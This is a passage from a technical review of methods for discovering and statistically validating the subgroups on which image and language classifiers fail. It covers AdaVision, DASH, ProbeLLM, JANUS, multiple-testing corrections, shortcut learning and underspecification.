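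In the next round, AdaVision takes up to three of the marked images, preferably failures, and averages their embeddings with random weights. It combines this average with the embedding of the text to make a new search query:

query = [sin((1 − λ)α) / sin α] · images + [sin(λα) / sin α] · text.

Here α is the angle between the two embeddings, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The query is close to earlier failures when λ is near 0 and close to the description when λ is near 1. The search can therefore move from stop signs in general towards snow-covered ones without drifting to other subjects. Small classifiers trained on the person's marks rank likely failures first. GPT-3, a language model, suggests further descriptions based on those that have already produced many failures.

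Forty people who had taken graduate courses in machine learning or a related subject tried AdaVision on an image classifier, an object detector or a captioning model. They spent 15 to 20 minutes with the full tool and the same time with a version that searched only by description. On average, they found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. Twelve people found at least two distinct weaknesses with the full tool, but only one person did with the simpler version. Both versions searched LAION-5B, so the improvement came from the steering, not from a larger pool of images. For example, users found that a large classifier called ViT-H/14 tended to label images of kitchen counters as microwaves.

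Gao and colleagues also compared AdaVision with Domino on six ImageNet classes, including bananas, brooms and lemons. Each method supplied five descriptions per class. The researchers retrieved 50 new matching images from LAION-5B for each description and counted the failures. Domino took part twice, with two different ways of writing captions. The average failure rates, in per cent, were:

| Images | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
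|---|---|---|
| Plain description of the class | 1.3 | 15.7 |
| ImageNet validation images | 11.5 | 23.7 |
| Domino, first caption method | 8.6 | 20.4 |
| Domino, second caption method | 7.3 | 25.5 |
| AdaVision | 28.5 | 56.9 |

Gao and colleagues summarise AdaVision's failure rates as two to three times Domino's, though the exact ratios range from 2.2 to 3.9. The table leaves out Domino descriptions that made no sense or didn't mention the class. These were 61.6% of the descriptions from the first caption method and 33.3% of those from the second. Some of the remaining descriptions were clear but missed the cause of the failures. For example, ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new images that matched "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom".

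The comparison favours AdaVision in some ways. Its users had searched LAION-5B, which also supplied the test images, while Domino had only the ImageNet validation images. The researchers also chose the five AdaVision descriptions per class that had produced the most failures, and one researcher ran the AdaVision sessions for two of the six classes. However, most of the weakness was not specific to LAION-5B. On AdaVision's descriptions, ViT-H/14 failed on 27.4% of new LAION-5B images and 23.3% of images from Google.

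### Searching for objects that aren't there

A person can steer only a few searches at a time. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, automated the search for one kind of error in vision-language models. The tested model answers a question such as "Can you see a dam in this image?", and an error is a "yes" when the object is absent. The model is then in effect a classifier with two labels. DASH repeats the search for each of 380 objects:

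1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without showing it. One version of DASH uses these descriptions as search queries. The other has an image generator draw each scene, then adjusts the generator's inputs to make the image more misleading.
2. For each query, DASH retrieves the 20 closest images from ReLAION-5B, a cleaned-up release of LAION-5B. It keeps an image if the tested model answers "yes" and a separate object detector gives the object a confidence below 0.1.
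3. DASH retrieves 50 more images similar to each one it kept, leaves out near-duplicates, and applies the same two conditions. This step tests whether the error recurs on similar images.
4. It merges groups of similar images into clusters.

The adjustment in step 1 minimises

−log p − log(1 − d),

where p is the tested model's probability of answering "yes" and d is the detector's confidence that the object is present. An image with p = 0.9 and d = 0.05 scores about 0.16. If the generator simply drew the object, p might rise to 0.99 and d to 0.95, for a score of about 3. The second term therefore steers the generator away from the easy solution.

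The generated images serve only as search queries. Every image in the final clusters comes from the web, so the generator's artefacts are not a concern.

Augustin and colleagues applied both versions to three models, PaliGemma and two variants of LLaVA-NeXT, and found more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images. These totals combine the results of six searches, so some images are probably counted more than once. Generated queries led to 11,756 clusters and written queries to 7,525.

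The written queries mostly led to understandable confusions, such as reporting a fireboat in pictures of police water cannons. The generated images also led to errors that few people would have guessed, such as PaliGemma reporting a leopard in pictures of beads and a bathtub in pictures of colourful bath bombs. DASH adjusts each generated image based on the tested model's answers, so the image can end up far from what the language model first suggested.

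The detector decides whether an object is absent, so its mistakes could cause correct answers to be counted as errors. The researchers checked ten images for each of the 380 objects from one of the PaliGemma searches. The object was visible in 5.2% of these images and another 7.8% were unclear, which leaves 87% as definite errors. The same check gave worse results for POPE, a fixed benchmark. Of the 137 POPE images on which PaliGemma had supposedly reported an absent object, 25.5% contained the object and 22.6% were unclear.

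The search also found errors that testing on ordinary datasets had missed. For example, PaliGemma reported a sausage in pictures of baobab trees. For this and several other errors, Augustin and colleagues looked up the most similar images in two widely used collections, one with 80,000 images and the other with 1.7 million. PaliGemma answered correctly on all of them. The larger collection had many trees, but apparently none similar enough to a baobab to reveal the error.

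### Spending a fixed budget of questions

For language models, the tester can generate questions instead of images, but also needs the correct answers. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from benchmark questions the tested model got wrong. A language model then writes new questions, up to a fixed limit of 100 per benchmark, using web search and a Python interpreter to work out and check the reference answers.

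The search has to divide its budget between looking for new weaknesses and examining those it has already found. ProbeLLM keeps two trees of questions. In the "macro" tree, each new question should be about a topic unlike those covered so far. In the "micro" tree, it is a small variation on an earlier question. To choose which question v to build on next, among those that follow from question u, ProbeLLM takes the highest value of

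p̂(v) + β·√(ln N(u) / N(v)).

N(v) is the number of times the search has built on v, and p̂(v) is the share of the resulting questions that the tested model got wrong. N(u) is the same count for u, and β sets how strongly the search favours questions it has rarely tried. Suppose β = 0.5 and N(u) = 40. A question that has led to 12 failures in 20 attempts scores 0.60 + 0.21 = 0.81. One that has led to one failure in two attempts scores 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18, so the search tries it next, although its failure rate is lower. As attempts accumulate, the second term shrinks and the failure rate counts for more.

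ProbeLLM then embeds each failed question together with a description of the mistake, so that the clusters reflect both the topic and how the tested model failed. A language model describes each cluster based on a few typical failures. It also receives failures from the edge of the cluster, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. These pairs help it avoid describing the cluster too broadly.

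Huang and colleagues tested 12 language models with questions based on five benchmarks. For Llama 3.1 8B, the failures ProbeLLM found formed 19 clusters, while about the same number of failures on the existing benchmarks formed four. Three other models showed a similar difference. However, between 32% and 51% of failures fit no cluster in the five models for which the paper gives this figure. Each question cost less than $0.10.

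Five annotators checked a sample of the questions and judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct. That is good for automatic generation, but the remaining 6.4% matter more for strong models. If a model with a 30% failure rate answered all of those questions correctly and ProbeLLM marked each answer wrong, those questions would make up about a fifth of the model's failures.

### A second distribution in place of the first

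The main objection to these methods is that the new inputs also come from a particular distribution, that of a generator or a web collection, and nobody chose it to match the inputs a classifier will meet in use. A failure rate over many kinds of input z is

P(error) = Σ P(z) · P(error | z).

An auxiliary model can produce some kinds of input too often or too rarely, and the inputs it produces can be easier or harder to classify than real ones.

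A classifier's failure rate can be different on generated images than on real ones because the generator produces some attributes too often. About one real crayfish in 10,000 is blue, but Wiles and colleagues found a blue one in 9% of the generated images they inspected. If a classifier missed half of all blue crayfish and 2% of the others, its failure rate would be 6.3% on the generated images and 2.0% on real crayfish. A tester who knew how common each colour was could correct for this by giving the blue images less weight, but for most attributes nobody knows the true frequency.

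Reweighting can't correct images that look wrong. *Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data* (2023) separates differences in content, such as missing human figures, from unrealistic textures and from distorted objects, such as a two-headed fish. The effect of these differences on classifiers varies greatly. *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025) reports that an ImageNet classifier's top three answers included the correct label for 83.4% of real cat and dog images, but only 14.7% of synthetic ones. In *GenSyn10* (2026), by contrast, classifiers trained on real CIFAR-10 images were up to 96.86% accurate on generated images of the same ten classes. Those images were only 32 pixels wide, which may have hidden many flaws.

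Generated images can also be too easy. ResNet-50 failed on 0.48% of the flies that Wiles and colleagues generated but on 8% of the flies in the ImageNet test set. The rates for Persian cats were 0.11% and 16%. The researchers suggest that the generated images show more typical examples than real photographs do. Even the 4.11% failure rate for generated flies on flowers is only about half the rate for real flies of all kinds, so it can't be used to estimate how often the classifier fails in use.

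Better generators won't necessarily solve this. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers entirely on images from generators released between 2022 and 2025. The newer generators drew more realistic pictures, but the resulting classifiers did worse on real test images. The paper found that the newer generators produce attractive pictures that cover less of the variety in real images. Generators also have error slices. *FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found more than 247,000 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and linked them to subjects that were scarce in its training data. A generator may therefore be least reliable for the rare inputs that a tester most needs.

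The labels of generated images can also be wrong, because they are taken from the prompt. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes and Goldblum, 2025) shows that generators often get details wrong, such as the number or colour of objects. Wiles and colleagues checked 2,000 generated images and found that 3.95% did not show the requested class and 1.45% showed something from a different family. The second figure is higher than any baseline failure rate in their main experiment.

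Wrong labels could produce a pattern like the reported one. If the generator sometimes drew a bee when asked for a fly on a flower, the classifier would correctly answer "bee" and the pipeline would count that as a failure. The check of 2,000 images can't rule this out, because it included only ten images per class and didn't cover the discovered captions.

When a language model writes the test questions, the measured failure rate depends on that model as well as on the one being tested. GPT-5.2 failed on 32% of ProbeLLM's questions when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and on 46% when Llama 3.3 70B did. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 31% and 56%, so the two tested models were about level on the first set of questions and ten points apart on the second. Huang and colleagues conclude that ProbeLLM works with different question writers, and it did find several clusters of failures each time.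 Some of the difference in rates could come from wrong reference answers, which a weaker question writer may produce more often.

### How far the replies go

The pipeline compares two failure rates from the same generator, so flaws that all the images share, such as slightly odd textures, don't explain a ninefold increase. Flaws that the extra words introduce still could. Other generators help to separate the two. Wiles and colleagues made 30 images of each kind with DALL·E 2, and the number of flies that the classifier called bees rose from none to nine when the prompt mentioned a flower, which is very unlikely to be chance. With Stable Diffusion, total failures on flies rose only from one to two.

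There is also some evidence that classifiers with higher error on generated images tend to have higher error on real ones. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports this correlation in an experiment with eight ImageNet classes of big cats and bears, even though a neural network could tell the real images from the generated ones almost perfectly. The paper also shows that a classifier can do well on generated images and badly on real ones, which a tester with only generated images would never notice. All the classifiers in the comparison were trained only on generated images, so the correlation may not hold for classifiers trained on photographs.

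Confirming failures on real inputs is a much better answer. A correctly labelled photograph that a classifier gets wrong is a real failure, however the tester found it, and a few dozen similar failures show a weakness worth investigating. Developers can also use such images to fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples). AdaVision and DASH meet this standard for most of the failures they report, but Wiles and colleagues had no real failures to show for most of the 36 extra pairs.

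Testing on real images still doesn't show how often a model fails in use. DASH-B, a benchmark that Augustin and colleagues built from their results, includes 1,341 images in which the named object is absent. PaliGemma 2, a newer version of PaliGemma, wrongly reported the object in 59.1% of them, compared with 2.7% on POPE. A high rate is unsurprising because DASH-B contains only images that had already misled two other models. To estimate how much a weakness matters, a tester also needs to know how often it comes up in use.

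Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline, like a search of a fixed dataset, can't show that a classifier has no other weaknesses. Augustin and colleagues point out that even a web collection as large as ReLAION-5B may hold too few similar images to show that an error is systematic. Gao and colleagues warn that LAION-5B may not suit medical or satellite images, and that CLIP retrieves less accurately when a description involves several relations between objects. A hospital that wants more X-rays of collapsed lungs without a chest drain would probably do better to search its own archive.

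## Whether the reported subgroups are real

A slice discovery method might return twenty photographs of broccoli on pizza, most of which the classifier got wrong. The classifier may still be good at recognising broccoli on pizza in general. The twenty photographs may not be typical, and a search through many groups will find some with a high error rate by chance.

### A test with fifteen people

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measured how often people draw the right conclusion from reported subgroups. They trained a network to recognise objects in COCO photographs, without planting any errors. They then ran Domino and PlaneSpot on photographs of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Both methods cluster images by similarity and by how the network did on them. The researchers took each method's top four groups for each object and,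 for comparison, made 20 groups of randomly chosen errors.

The participants were 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning. Each looked at 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, they saw up to 20 images with the errors marked, described the kind of image on which the classifier seemed to fail, and selected the images that matched their description. Three people saw each group, and the study collected 180 hypotheses in total.

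The researchers then checked each hypothesis on new images. They used CLIP to find photographs of the same object that resembled the description, and kept up to 40 that actually matched it. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the classifier's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the 100 that best fitted a plain description of the object. They could check 136 of the hypotheses, those with at least 15 matching images.

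| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses (%) | Average number of matching images, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73 | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49 | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35 | 8.8 |

The only statistically significant difference in the share of correct hypotheses was between Domino and random errors. Both methods' slices had significantly more matching images than the random errors did, and participants found the slices easier to describe. But PlaneSpot's slices led to a correct hypothesis only about half the time. Random errors did so 35% of the time, so people can often find a real weakness without any slice discovery method.

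Johnson and colleagues measured coherence by the number of matching images, which did not predict whether a hypothesis was correct (correlation 0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on Domino and PlaneSpot slices.

People also disagreed about what a slice showed. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the 40 slices, and gave three different descriptions for 30%. In a pilot study, people often described a slice as two groups joined by "or", so the main study asked for a single group.

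The study was small, and its statistical tests treated the hypotheses as independent even though each person wrote twelve of them and each slice had three. The evidence for Domino's advantage is therefore somewhat weaker than the reported p-value of 0.0007 suggests.

The percentages also depend on how the researchers found the matching images. CLIP tends to retrieve clear, typical views. The classifier recognised the broccoli in 88% of the photographs that CLIP ranked highest, but in 58% of all broccoli photographs. In the main analysis, 51% of hypotheses were correct. This fell to 37% when the researchers compared against all photographs of the object, and rose to 68% when they used a search that favoured images closer to the full description than to the object's name alone. Domino ranked first and random errors last in all three analyses, and coherence did not predict correctness in any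 of them.

Domino did better here than in the test by Gao and colleagues, where classifiers failed at close to their usual rate on images matching its automatic captions. It may have done better because people describe slices better than the captioning models did, but the two studies also tested different classifiers.

### Why a coherent group can mislead

Plumb and colleagues give an example that explains the missing correlation. Suppose a test set has 200 photographs of zebras with people, and the classifier gets 180 of them right. A method that looks for high error can return only the 20 it gets wrong. A developer who sees that group would conclude that the classifier always fails on photographs of zebras with people, when its error rate on them is 10%.

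A group is coherent if its images fit the description, but checking whether the hypothesis is correct requires looking at all the images that fit, including those the method left out. A method that rewards high error is likely to leave out images the classifier gets right, so Johnson and colleagues were not surprised by their result.

CB-SLICE is an extreme case because it clusters only the errors, so every group has a 100% error rate by design. Konforti and colleagues defend small, uniform groups by arguing that a broad slice can hide several distinct failures, each of which may need its own fix. They therefore score a group mainly by whether its members belong to the same known slice, and less by how much of that slice it covers. This makes sense for a developer who already knows that a slice is weak and wants to understand why, but establishing that it is weak also requires looking at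 the inputs the classifier got right.

For this reason, Yang and colleagues designed SemSlicer to collect every text that matches a description, including those the classifier gets right. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should also look for counterexamples, images that fit the user's hypothesis but the classifier handles correctly. Most tools instead retrieve more images like the failures, which can strengthen a false belief.

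### Patterns that arise by chance

When Plumb and colleagues tested methods on pictures of simple shapes, only 2% to 9% of the groups each method reported matched no planted slice. But the classifiers were about 99% accurate outside the planted slices, so unlike ordinary classifiers, they made few stray errors that a method could mistake for a pattern. The researchers couldn't calculate the same figure for photographs because nobody knew all the slices on which those classifiers were weak.

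Suppose an auditor tests 40 candidate groups at the 5% significance level, and the classifier is equally accurate on all of them. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one group looks significantly worse is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.87.

Such an audit would report at least one false weakness 87% of the time. If the classifier gets 20% of all inputs wrong and each group contains 50 inputs, the worst of the 40 groups will typically have an error rate of about 33% by chance alone.

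The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 40 candidates, a group is reported only if its p-value is below 0.00125, which keeps the chance of any false report to at most 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank r for which the p-value is at most q·r/40, and reports the first r groups. With q = 0.10, the group with the smallest p-value is reported if that value is below 0.0025, and the first two groups are both reported if their p-values are below 0.005. If the tests are independent, on average at most 10% of the reported groups will be false.

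These corrections work only if the auditor counts every candidate. *meval* (2025) warns against choosing which subgroups to test after seeing the results, known as HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known"). It also notes that correcting for very many comparisons can hide real differences. An auditor can avoid most of this problem by searching one part of the data and testing the few best candidates on another. *SubROC* (2025) does this, and compares each candidate with 1,000 random groups of the same size and mix of labels.

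Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for both the search and the test. *Chiseling* (2025) describes an algorithm that wastes less data. It starts with the whole population and gradually shrinks the region of interest, using only the data it has already excluded to decide where to cut next. The examples still inside the region were not used to choose it, so they remain a fair sample for testing it. The algorithm can test several regions in turn, using part of the 5% error allowance for each.

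### JANUS

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) introduced JANUS, a procedure for deciding which proposed error patterns to report. They applied it to a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but JANUS needs only a record of which answers were wrong, so it also works for classifiers.

1. Fix a list of yes-or-no properties before looking at the errors, such as whether a question is longer than the median.
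2. Split the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each property, subtract the error rate of the discovery examples without it from the error rate of those with it.
3. Create "decoys" by shuffling a property's yes and no labels among the discovery examples. A decoy has as many yes labels as the real property, but any relation to the errors is accidental. Calculate the same difference for each decoy.
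4. Use the decoys to choose a threshold, and keep the properties whose difference reaches it in either direction.
5. Check these properties on the holdout set. Report a property only if the difference has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

To choose the threshold τ, JANUS estimates what share of the properties that pass would be false:

estimated false share = (L/K)·D(τ) / R(τ).

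L is the number of real properties and K the number of decoys, and R(τ) and D(τ) are how many of each reach the threshold τ. Suppose 6 of 10 real properties and 10 of 200 decoys show a difference of at least 25 points. Since 5% of the decoys pass, about 0.5 of the 10 real properties would pass by chance, so the estimated false share is 0.5/6, or about 8%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this share at or below 10%.

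In a controlled audit, the model had to find a code in a document made up of linked tables. Some questions needed a long chain of lookups, which the researchers expected to be difficult. The model got 58 of the 160 questions wrong, and JANUS confirmed six of ten properties:

| Property | Error with it (%) | Error without it (%) | Difference in discovery set (points) | Difference in holdout set (points) |
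|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65.0 | 7.5 | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5 | 24.2 | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, confusingly similar rows | 70.0 | 31.4 | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain, confusingly similar rows | 62.5 | 27.5 | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain, tables written as running text | 57.5 | 29.2 | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the end of the tables | 22.5 | 50.0 | −25 | −30 |

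Five of the six involve a long chain, so they are probably one weakness described in five ways.

JANUS confirmed no subgroups on samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue (150 questions, 7 properties) and LongBench v2 (115 questions, 41 properties). In the same data, SliceLine, which searches combinations of properties for high error, found groups with error rates of up to 57% on MuSiQue and 93% on LongBench v2, compared with 44% and 51% overall. These groups could be real, since SliceLine searched different candidates from JANUS, but nobody had tested them on separate data.

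A further analysis of LongBench v2 shows how much selection can exaggerate a difference. In the discovery set, 20 of 34 properties had a difference in error rate of at least 10 points, but only one passed a threshold set by decoys. The error rate was 36 points lower for examples with a high density of names and similar phrases, but the difference was 5 points in the holdout set.

Repantis and colleagues also compared JANUS with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at q = 0.10, followed by the same holdout check. Both confirmed the same six properties and nothing on the benchmarks. The researchers then shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so that every reported pattern was false by design. In separate simulations, they gave one property a real effect and counted how often JANUS confirmed it. The figures are in per cent:

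| Audit settings | False report, Benjamini–Hochberg | False report, JANUS | JANUS confirms a real 5-point effect | 10-point effect | 15-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 1.4 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| MuSiQue | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 9.7 |
| LongBench v2 | 1.4 | 8.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.8 |

JANUS made more false reports than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure in every setting. In a paired experiment on LongBench v2, increasing the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 reduced JANUS's rate of false reports from 8.4% to 3.7%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure may miss more real effects, but the simulations of real effects tested only JANUS. Still, the decoys showed no clear advantage over a standard test, and the more useful parts of JANUS are the fixed list of properties and the holdout check.

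Because detection rates were low, the two empty results are weak evidence against moderate weaknesses. A real difference had to be about 37 points in the first two settings, and 47 in the third, for JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time. With the LongBench v2 settings, a reported pattern would more likely be false than real if the only real effect was 10 points.

Repantis and colleagues give an approximate formula for estimating how many examples the holdout check needs. Suppose the true error rate is 55% inside a slice and 40% outside it, and the slice passes if the observed difference is at least 10 points. If half of all inputs belong to the slice, about 280 holdout examples give it an 80% chance of passing. If only 2% do, as with the vintage cars, it takes about 3,600.

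### Guarantees for every group at once

Another approach is to calculate error bars that hold for all groups at once. The auditor can then look at the data, pick the worst group and still trust its error bar. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) showed how to do this using only a model's predictions on held-out data.

Their method uses the bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data by drawing examples at random, with replacement, from the existing set. For each of several hundred such samples, the algorithm calculates how much each group's performance differs from its original value and records the largest difference. It scales the differences by group size, because otherwise the smallest groups would tend to have the largest ones. The 95th percentile of these maximum differences then sets the error bars for all groups. This is less conservative than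 a Bonferroni correction because it accounts for the overlap between groups such as "women" and "women under 25".

The guarantee can cover infinitely many groups if they have a simple form, such as all ranges of a numerical attribute, but it is exact only for large samples. In one simulation, error bars that should have held in 90% of trials held in 84% with 100 examples and 88% with 1,600.

Cherian and Candès distinguish between certifying that a model performs well enough on a group and flagging a group on which it does badly. A false certificate can expose people to a harmful model, while a false flag mostly leads to an unnecessary investigation. They therefore limit the chance of even one false certificate, but for flags they use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which allows a small share to be false.

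They tried both on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people that the news organisation ProPublica had obtained. Earlier work had found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The new audit covered combinations of race, sex and age, and flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average. It flagged nearly every group of people under 25, so part of the apparent racial difference also affected young defendants in general.

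This works for groups that someone can list or define in advance. When an algorithm has to find the groups, Cherian and Candès recommend using one part of the data to find a limited number of interpretable groups and the other part to test them.

### Significant groups with a doubtful description

A group can pass a strict statistical test and still be misleading. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They used a simplified version of Domino to define 15 groups on one set of images, then measured the classifier's accuracy on 22,281 others. After a Bonferroni correction, accuracy in 11 of the 15 groups differed significantly from accuracy on the remaining images, so chance is a poor explanation for most of these differences.

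The meaning of the groups is less clear. In the worst group, accuracy was 61%. The classifier recognised 98% of the enlarged hearts but only 2% of the normal ones, so it called almost every image in the group positive. This is partly because the method uses the classifier's predictions to assign images to groups, including the separate test images. Bissoto and colleagues found no recorded attribute that explained the group.

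They described another group as men with a high body mass index (BMI) and suggested sending such patients for manual assessment, because the classifier detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts in that group. But when they grouped patients by recorded attributes, the classifier detected 48% of the enlarged hearts among all men and 47% among patients with a BMI above 40, compared with 47% overall. Neither of these groups is exactly men with a high BMI, but together the rates suggest that the 10% applies to the images the method selected and not to heavy men in general. There was a similar gap for a group from a second embedding that they described as older patients. The classifier detected 17% of the enlarged hearts in that group but 45% among all patients over 60.

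Bissoto and colleagues argue that even an unexplained group is useful, because a hospital can send images that fall into it to a specialist. This is reasonable, since the method can assign a new image to a group without knowing the diagnosis. But the hospital should then select images using the method's group assignments, not an untested description of the group.

### What a report of a slice should contain

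A believable report needs a description that someone else can apply without seeing the classifier's answers. Writing one can take more care than it seems. For "people feeding a giraffe", Johnson and colleagues had to specify that at least one person is visible, and that either the person is holding food or the giraffe has food in its mouth.

A report of a subgroup should give the error rate on a random sample of all the inputs that fit the subgroup's description, not on the group the method returned. It should also give the sample size, an error bar and the error rate on comparable inputs. If the sample came from a search engine or an embedding, the comparison inputs should come from the same source, because retrieved images can be easier or harder than usual.

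The report should also state how many candidate slices the auditor searched, whether they tested the slice on data not used in the search, and how they corrected for multiple tests. If the auditor finds nothing, the report should state the smallest difference the audit could reliably have detected.

For the vintage cars, such a report might list 96 errors on 300 randomly chosen new photographs, or 32%, compared with 3% on other images. If the auditor had tested 40 descriptions, a Bonferroni correction would widen the error bar from about 27–37% to 23–41%. Even 23% is far above 3%, so a developer could reasonably treat the weakness as real.

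## What stays untested when the data distribution is assumed fixed

The 32% error rate for vintage cars applies to photographs from the source that supplied the 300 new ones. The rate could be quite different on pictures from elsewhere, such as scans of old prints. Any method that searches a dataset has this limit, and how much it matters depends on how closely later inputs resemble that dataset.

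### Where the assumption enters

Eyuboglu and colleagues assume a fixed data distribution in their definition of the slice discovery problem. The "rare" slices in their benchmark are also fairly common, at 1% to 10% of a class.

Wang and colleagues say a major limitation of InfEmbed is that the validation set has to include the kind of error the user is looking for. Zhang and colleagues concede that the coverage and bias of the dataset limit what GH-ESD can discover. One of their hypotheses was that detectors fail on cars largely hidden by trees, but too few examples matched the description to draw a conclusion.

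### Slices that the test set misses

Suppose a slice has a prevalence of 1 in 10,000. The chance that a test set of 5,000 random examples contains none of it is

(1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 = 0.61.

Even when the slice is present, it usually contributes a single example. If the classifier gets 40% of the slice wrong, only 18% of all such test sets contain any error from it. A clustering algorithm needs at least two errors to find a pattern, and fewer than 2% of the test sets contain that many.

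A larger test set helps, but it needs about 30,000 examples to have a 95% chance of including the slice at all. Wang and colleagues searched 5,000 ImageNet photographs for groups of at least 25. A test set would need 250,000 examples to contain 25 from this slice on average. Some methods instead set the minimum as a share of the data. SliceLine's usual minimum of 1% would rule out this slice however large the dataset was.

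A tester who finds no inputs of a particular kind among n examples can still put an upper limit on how common that kind is. If its prevalence is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the prevalence is below about 3/n. For 5,000 examples the limit is 6 in 10,000, which is six times the prevalence in this case. The limit applies only to the source of the examples, and a kind of X-ray missing from one hospital's archive may be common at another.

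### A shortcut that always agrees with the label

More data from the same source can't reveal a shortcut that never fails there. Imagine a collection of X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung has a chest drain and nobody else does. Classifier A looks at the lung and classifier B looks only for the drain:

| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | Share of the data | Answer of A | Answer of B |
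|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 50% | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| No | No | 50% | Not collapsed | Not collapsed |
| Yes | No | 0% | Collapsed | Not collapsed |
| No | Yes | 0% | Not collapsed | Collapsed |

A and B give the same answer on every image that this source can supply. Both have zero error, overall and on every slice, so an auditor has no residual to predict and a slice discovery method has no errors to group. But A is right about every untreated patient with a collapsed lung, and B is wrong about all of them. In the real X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied, 20% of the collapsed lungs had no drain, which is why the radiologist could find the problem.

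One of Wang and colleagues' experiments depended on breaking the fixed-distribution assumption. They trained a network to sort hand X-rays into five age groups, after adding a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image from one group but to none of the test images. InfEmbed found a slice of errors from the altered group, and about 80% of the training images that contributed most to those errors carried the added signal. If the test images from that group had carried it too, the network could have used it to label them correctly, and InfEmbed would probably have found no such slice.

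The data alone don't determine which feature a classifier should use. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, give the example of birds photographed in nature and cars photographed in cities, where either the object or its background is enough to predict the label. A person knows that the label refers to the object's shape. For traffic signs, however, relying on colour more than shape can be sensible, so no general rule can replace knowledge of the task.

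Teney and colleagues also trained several models on the same data while penalising them for relying on the same features. When the task was to answer questions about images, this produced three models that gave identical answers to most questions but relied on different parts of the images. A developer can learn from such a result that the data allow several solutions, but still needs other data or expert knowledge to choose between them.

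A shortcut in the data doesn't always cause failures. In *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, Li (2026) studied a simple classifier with one dependable feature and one shortcut. Li found that a correlation in the training data, the classifier's use of it, and failure on new data need not occur together.

### Equal scores from different classifiers

A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β is how many people each infected person infects per day and D is how many days they stay infectious. Early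 data determine only this difference. With β = 0.5 and D = 5 the rate is 0.3, and with β = 0.35 and D = 20 it is also 0.3. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, but the share of the population infected at once peaks at 23% in the first and 58% in the second.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet to see whether the same thing happens with classifiers. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines random choices such as the network's starting values. Their average accuracy on the ordinary validation images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, their average accuracy was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 22 times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary images poorly predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

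The copies differed less on new photographs than on artificially altered ones. On ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, the standard deviation was only about twice that on comparable ImageNet photographs. In a test of ten eye-disease classifiers, accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test set. Ten skin-disease classifiers also varied more on some skin types, but chance could explain most of that variation. The experiments gave strong evidence of divergence on artificially altered images and weaker evidence on unaltered ones. All were laboratory tests meant to imitate real use, and the networks are now old.

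Newer systems can show the same problem. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) made six versions of a speech recognition model by adapting it to 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings, changing only the random seed. The share of words the versions got wrong differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings. The version with the best audiobook score did worst on Common Voice.

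An ordinary error bar describes one trained model, so it doesn't include this kind of variation. For Black speakers in another collection, the error bar for a single version was 1.76 points wide, while the six versions covered a range of 4.68 points. A company that retrains its model therefore can't assume the previous audit still applies. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) makes a related point about medical imaging, where variation between training runs means more evidence is needed to show that one model is better than another.

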